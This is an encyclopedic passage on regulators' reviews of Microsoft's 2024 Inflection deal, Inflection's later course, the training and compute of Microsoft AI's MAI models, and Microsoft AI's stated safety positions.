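The CMA opened its formal investigation in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. It first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to come under common control, and an enterprise is defined as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Bare assets do not count, and a company has not acquired an enterprise if it only gets what it could have bought or hired separately on the open market.

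Microsoft argued that it had acquired bare assets. It said that no job offer depended on other people accepting theirs, and that some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could license that technology to others, and that the people who had moved were working only on Microsoft's projects.

The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the team that develops it is the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects and ways of working that could start at once, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people separately. The team was also continuing Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. In the CMA's view, the staff and their know-how were enough to make an enterprise, and the licence reinforced this.

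A merger must also be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used a second test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. It measured this by web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. Copilot and Pi each had at most 5%. The CMA reached a combined share of 60–70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in it in 2019. Without ChatGPT, the share would have been no more than 10%, and the merger would not have met the test on this measure.

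The CMA established that it had the power to review the deal, but found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its traffic had barely grown while many rivals' had risen. The CMA accepted that Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors. But those competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence, the quality Inflection advertised most, as a serious threat, and they could copy many of its planned features if users came to value them. Inflection had only just begun doing business with companies, and none of the potential customers who had tried its models identified any advantage over established suppliers' models.

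The ruling's most important finding for other companies is that hiring a team can be a merger. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer at the law firm Steptoe, warned that "a vast number of companies" might have to assess their own hiring in this light (Steptoe, 2024). The rule on bare assets should exclude most ordinary recruitment, though the CMA set no number of employees at which hiring becomes a merger. Its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), lists no further steps after it published the full decision in October 2024.

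### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, or a "concentration" in its terms. The Commission pointed to Inflection's announcement that it would shift its focus to a different business, according to the Commission statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted. The deal was too small to require notifying the Commission, but seven member states asked it to examine the deal anyway.

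On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice made those requests unusable. It ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a member state cannot refer a merger to the Commission if it has no power to review the merger under its own law, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2024) explains. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced that it would take no decision, Foo reported for Reuters. The Dutch authority, ACM, responded by calling for a new power to review mergers below the usual thresholds.

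Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered whether it could review the deal itself. German law covers some takeovers of companies with little revenue if the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. The authority examined the contracts and concluded in November 2024 that the deal was a de facto takeover. The price was high enough, but Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that German law allowed it to review such deals and prohibit them if necessary.

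### The American inquiry

In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection. According to the passage Siegler quotes, the agency wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding review. If the FTC found that Microsoft should have reported the deal, it could ask a court to fine the company and suspend the transaction during a full investigation.

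The FTC has also been conducting a broader investigation into whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of the market for business software and cloud computing. This is separate from the question of whether Microsoft should have reported the Inflection deal. In late 2024 the agency demanded records about the company's AI operations going back to 2016, and it was still pursuing the investigation in March 2025 under the new administration, according to Fortune. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors by February 2026.

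In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look into acqui-hires by large technology companies. A few weeks later, Warren and colleagues mentioned the Inflection inquiry in a letter to him but gave no result. The FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

### Inflection after the deal

Sean White, formerly Mozilla's chief research and development officer, had to rebuild Inflection with a new team. The company announced new leaders in May 2024 in *Inflection Redefines the Future of AI*. In *Redefining the Future of AI*, White offered businesses beta access to the company's technology, with custom personalities to match their brands.

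Pi stayed online but was no longer the priority. In August 2024 Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send, to reduce the load on its GPUs while it built up its business with companies. It also let users export their data, which could help them move conversations to another service. A year after the deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described a company more interested in practical business uses than in superintelligence.

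Inflection still does some technical work on models. An undated company page, *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence*, lists research on fine-tuning, voice and distillation (training one model to imitate another). It does not announce a successor to Inflection-2.5.

In August 2026 Inflection reportedly returned to consumer products with Pi Journeys, a companion meant to adapt to a person's stage of life and keep up a relationship over time. The source is *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026), a news briefing by the consultancy Renascence that summarises other outlets and wrongly dates the Microsoft deal to 2025. It includes neither user numbers nor the name of the model the product runs on.

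## Microsoft AI's models and Child's public record, 2024 to 2026

When the Inflection team arrived in 2024, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The contract also capped the size of Microsoft's training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Although Microsoft was far richer than Inflection, the team had less freedom there to train very large models.

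### The end of the OpenAI limit

In August 2025 Microsoft AI began public testing of MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100 GPUs, three times as many as Inflection had used for Inflection-2, but did not publish its size or training compute. The model entered the text ranking of LMArena, where people vote on anonymous answers, in 13th place. The value of the contract's cap does not appear to be public, so it is unclear how much it limited this model.

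Microsoft and OpenAI lifted most of the restrictions in October 2025. Their new agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It still limited the compute Microsoft could use for AGI work that used OpenAI's technology, but the limit was well above the largest training runs of the time. In November Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist.

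Microsoft reorganised again in March 2026, when Nadella removed Copilot from Suleyman's responsibilities so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, interviewed Ali Farhadi, who by August was leading the Superintelligence team and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the rewritten agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By July, Microsoft was using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*).

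### How Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* is more than a hundred pages long and describes the model's training in far more detail than Inflection ever gave for its models.

The underlying pretrained model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them, or 3.6%, for each token. Its 78 layers alternate between dense layers, where every token passes through the same small network, and expert layers, which each contain 512 such networks, called experts. In an expert layer, a component called a router picks eight experts for each token.

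Most of the model's attention is sparse. In five of every six layers, a position draws only on the 512 most recent positions, and in the sixth it can draw on all earlier ones. With sequences of 16,384 tokens, the length used for most of the training, this takes about a fifth of the comparisons of full attention. Child and his coauthors explored the same principle in the Sparse Transformer, though Microsoft AI took this arrangement from Google's Gemma 3.

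The main run trained on 30 trillion tokens, 55% of them code, using 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Two shorter stages added 3.55 trillion tokens and trained the model to handle sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. The team had about 300 billion tokens of mathematics, as many as were used to train GPT-3, and trained on them more than five times on average. It had so much general web text that it used only about half.

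Microsoft AI says it did not distil the model from another company's model. In its announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company argues that a distilled model is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. It also did not deliberately use text written by language models in pretraining, and it tried to remove such text from the data it had collected. Some will have remained, because the web pages date from as late as September 2025 and no filter catches everything.

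In preparing the data, the team still used a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba to find documents with nearly the same meaning, and OpenAI's tokenizer to split text into tokens. Language models also helped clean some sources, but they could only keep or delete passages, not write new ones.

### The scaling ladder and efficiency gain

Microsoft AI tests design changes on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with and without each change. It does this because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing every idea at full size would cost too much. The number of layers determines nearly everything else about each model in the series. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion.

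Within each experiment, every model is trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. Most architecture tests use 100 to 200, which Microsoft AI considers close to the best use of compute for this kind of model. The main run used about 860, to make the model cheaper to serve. Chinchilla's figure of 20 came from dense models, in which every parameter is active, so it isn't directly comparable.

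The team then fits a scaling law to the models of the current design, the baseline:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. A scales the part of the loss that training can remove, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute increases. E, a term the power laws of 2020 did not include, is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used.

Suppose a candidate design reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′. Solving the law for C gives the cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss, and dividing by C′ gives the efficiency gain (EG):

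EG = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) ÷ C′

A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to do as well as the candidate. A gain below 1 means the candidate is worse than the team's existing baseline. The loss is a weighted average over nearly 40 private tests of how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Half the weight is on code, so a change that helps with history or French but not with programming is unlikely to be adopted.

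Cost can mean FLOPs or time, and the choice can change the answer. The team compared its alternating layers with the more common design, which has experts in every layer. It kept the ratio of total to active parameters similar and used models of up to 2.6 billion active parameters. The averages were:

| Candidate design | EG by FLOPs | EG by training time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
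| Experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The baseline, which used alternating expert layers, would reach the same loss as a design with experts in every layer using 94% of the arithmetic and 73% of the time. Expert layers are slow for the arithmetic they do because the system has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results. With a shared expert added, the every-layer design needed less arithmetic than the baseline but still clearly more time, so the team kept its alternating layers.

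Increasing the number of experts from 256 to 512 gave an average gain of about 1.19, and 1,024 gave about 1.35, again measured by FLOPs. Microsoft AI chose 512 as a compromise between quality and the cost of training and running the model.

An earlier experiment on training data is the best argument for testing at several sizes, because tests on small models alone would have led the team to choose the wrong data. The team had prepared two mixtures, one heavy in code and the other in science and mathematics. In models with 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture did better on a science test. With 23 billion, it was ahead early on, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through a run of 20 trillion tokens. The cause was probably two science sources full of near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. Microsoft AI thinks the small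 model learned a lot from these sources, while the large one soon had nothing left to learn from them.

### Results and a compute estimate

After pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI reports that the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft AI chose that mid-sized model as its main rival, so these results do not show that MAI-Thinking-1 is among the strongest models of 2026.

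The company also left out a benchmark on which the model did badly, though it did disclose the score. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on MRCR, which tests counting and copying in very long texts, while the best published result was 95%. Microsoft AI says the test is easy to game, because training a much smaller model on 1,000 made-up examples raised that model's score above 90%. That is a fair reason to distrust the benchmark, but it does not explain why MAI-Thinking-1 was so far behind.

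The 6ND rule gives a rough figure for the pretraining compute. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This estimate is about 70% of the 10²⁵ FLOPs that Inflection stated for Inflection-2 in 2023. It omits reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps, and earlier experiments, including several thousand small models that the team trained just to choose the data mixture. The final pretraining run was probably no bigger than Inflection-2's, even though it came two and a half years later and a much larger company paid for it. The improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as the sparser design, the data and the reinforcement learning.

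### MAI-Base-2 and later models

Microsoft AI (2026) announced on 15 October that it had finished its next pretraining run, which was larger and produced MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion for each token. The run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

Those figures also give another estimate of the run's compute. A GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster could theoretically have done about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 38 days. At 10% of that limit, the run would have used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which corresponds to 27 trillion tokens. At 35%, it would have used 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which corresponds to 96 trillion tokens, about three times as many as MAI-Base-1 was trained on. The true figure is therefore probably nearer the lower estimate, which is still more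 compute than Inflection-2 used.

| Model | GPUs | Active parameters | Total parameters | Pretraining FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (2023) | 5,000 H100 | – | – | 10²⁵ (stated) |
| MAI-1-preview (2025) | 15,000 H100 | – | – | – |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 8,192 GB200 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ (estimate) |
| MAI-Base-2 (2026) | 16,000 GB200 | 80 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.3–4.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

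MAI-Base-2 has experts in every layer, the design that had scored 0.73 by time. That low score depended on the software in use then. Microsoft's engineers had since raised the share of the hardware's speed that expert layers achieve from 24% to 35%, as Le Monde Informatique explains, and this made the design practical. This is a reason to measure both FLOPs and time, because a design that does well by FLOPs and badly by time may only need better engineering.

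Microsoft says MAI-Base-2 uses compute 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently as MAI-Base-1. It also says that, depending on the test, the model needs 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer FLOPs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open Chinese model, to perform equally well. Suleyman quoted only the favourable end of that range to his staff, saying the new model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute. He added that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to a Business Insider story relayed in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Microsoft made that comparison in private, using confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot check it.

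A base model needs further training before it is useful to most people. In November, Microsoft described Rocket, its system for long runs of reinforcement learning. It said that MAI-Base-2, trained with Rocket, had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined measure of reasoning (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*).

Microsoft AI released its seven newest MAI models on 17 November 2026. Its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) mostly advertises them on price. MAI Code 2, for example, is supposed to reach 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft AI's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its general reasoning model.

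### Microsoft AI's positions on safety

Microsoft AI calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people and does not replace them. In the MAI-Thinking-1 announcement, it wrote that its models "must remain subordinate technologies under human control". It also wrote that they must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety. In training, it penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

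Before release, a Microsoft AI model has to pass a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse on them than the last accepted release. The team sets the pass mark relative to its recent training recipes. It plots how safe the resulting models were against how often they refused requests and how capable they were, then picks a point on that curve. This keeps the standard up to date, and the rule against getting worse sets a minimum. But a pass mainly shows that a model is about as safe as current methods allow without giving up too much usefulness, which may not be safe enough for a much more capable system.

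In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

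### Child's record since the move

Nothing public connects Child with any particular MAI model. The MAI-Thinking-1 report names "The Microsoft AI Team" as its author, with a shared email address, and has no contributor list among its listed sections or in its closing pages. Inflection had published its model announcements the same way.

The report does draw on papers that Child co-wrote. Its efficiency gain builds on the 2020 scaling laws, and its method for setting some of the model's initial parameters comes from GPT-2. The settings for removing near-duplicate documents follow MT-NLG, and the measure of how well a training run uses its hardware comes from PaLM. Many laboratories cite these papers as standard references, so the citations are not evidence that he worked on the model.

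Child does not give a job title or name a project at Microsoft on his homepage. The page is undated and puts the hiring in the past tense, so it does not establish that he still works there, but there appear to be no reports that he has left. He seems to have given no interviews or talks since the move, and press coverage of the Superintelligence team does not appear to mention him. Papers and patents seldom make the news, so he may have some that were not reported. He refers readers to his Google Scholar profile for his publications.

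Child's homepage also does not mention AI risk, alignment, timelines or governance, and he has no known public statements on these subjects. His stated aim of making machines "more helpful" is compatible with almost any view of the dangers. Working at Microsoft would not show that he shares the company's positions on human control.
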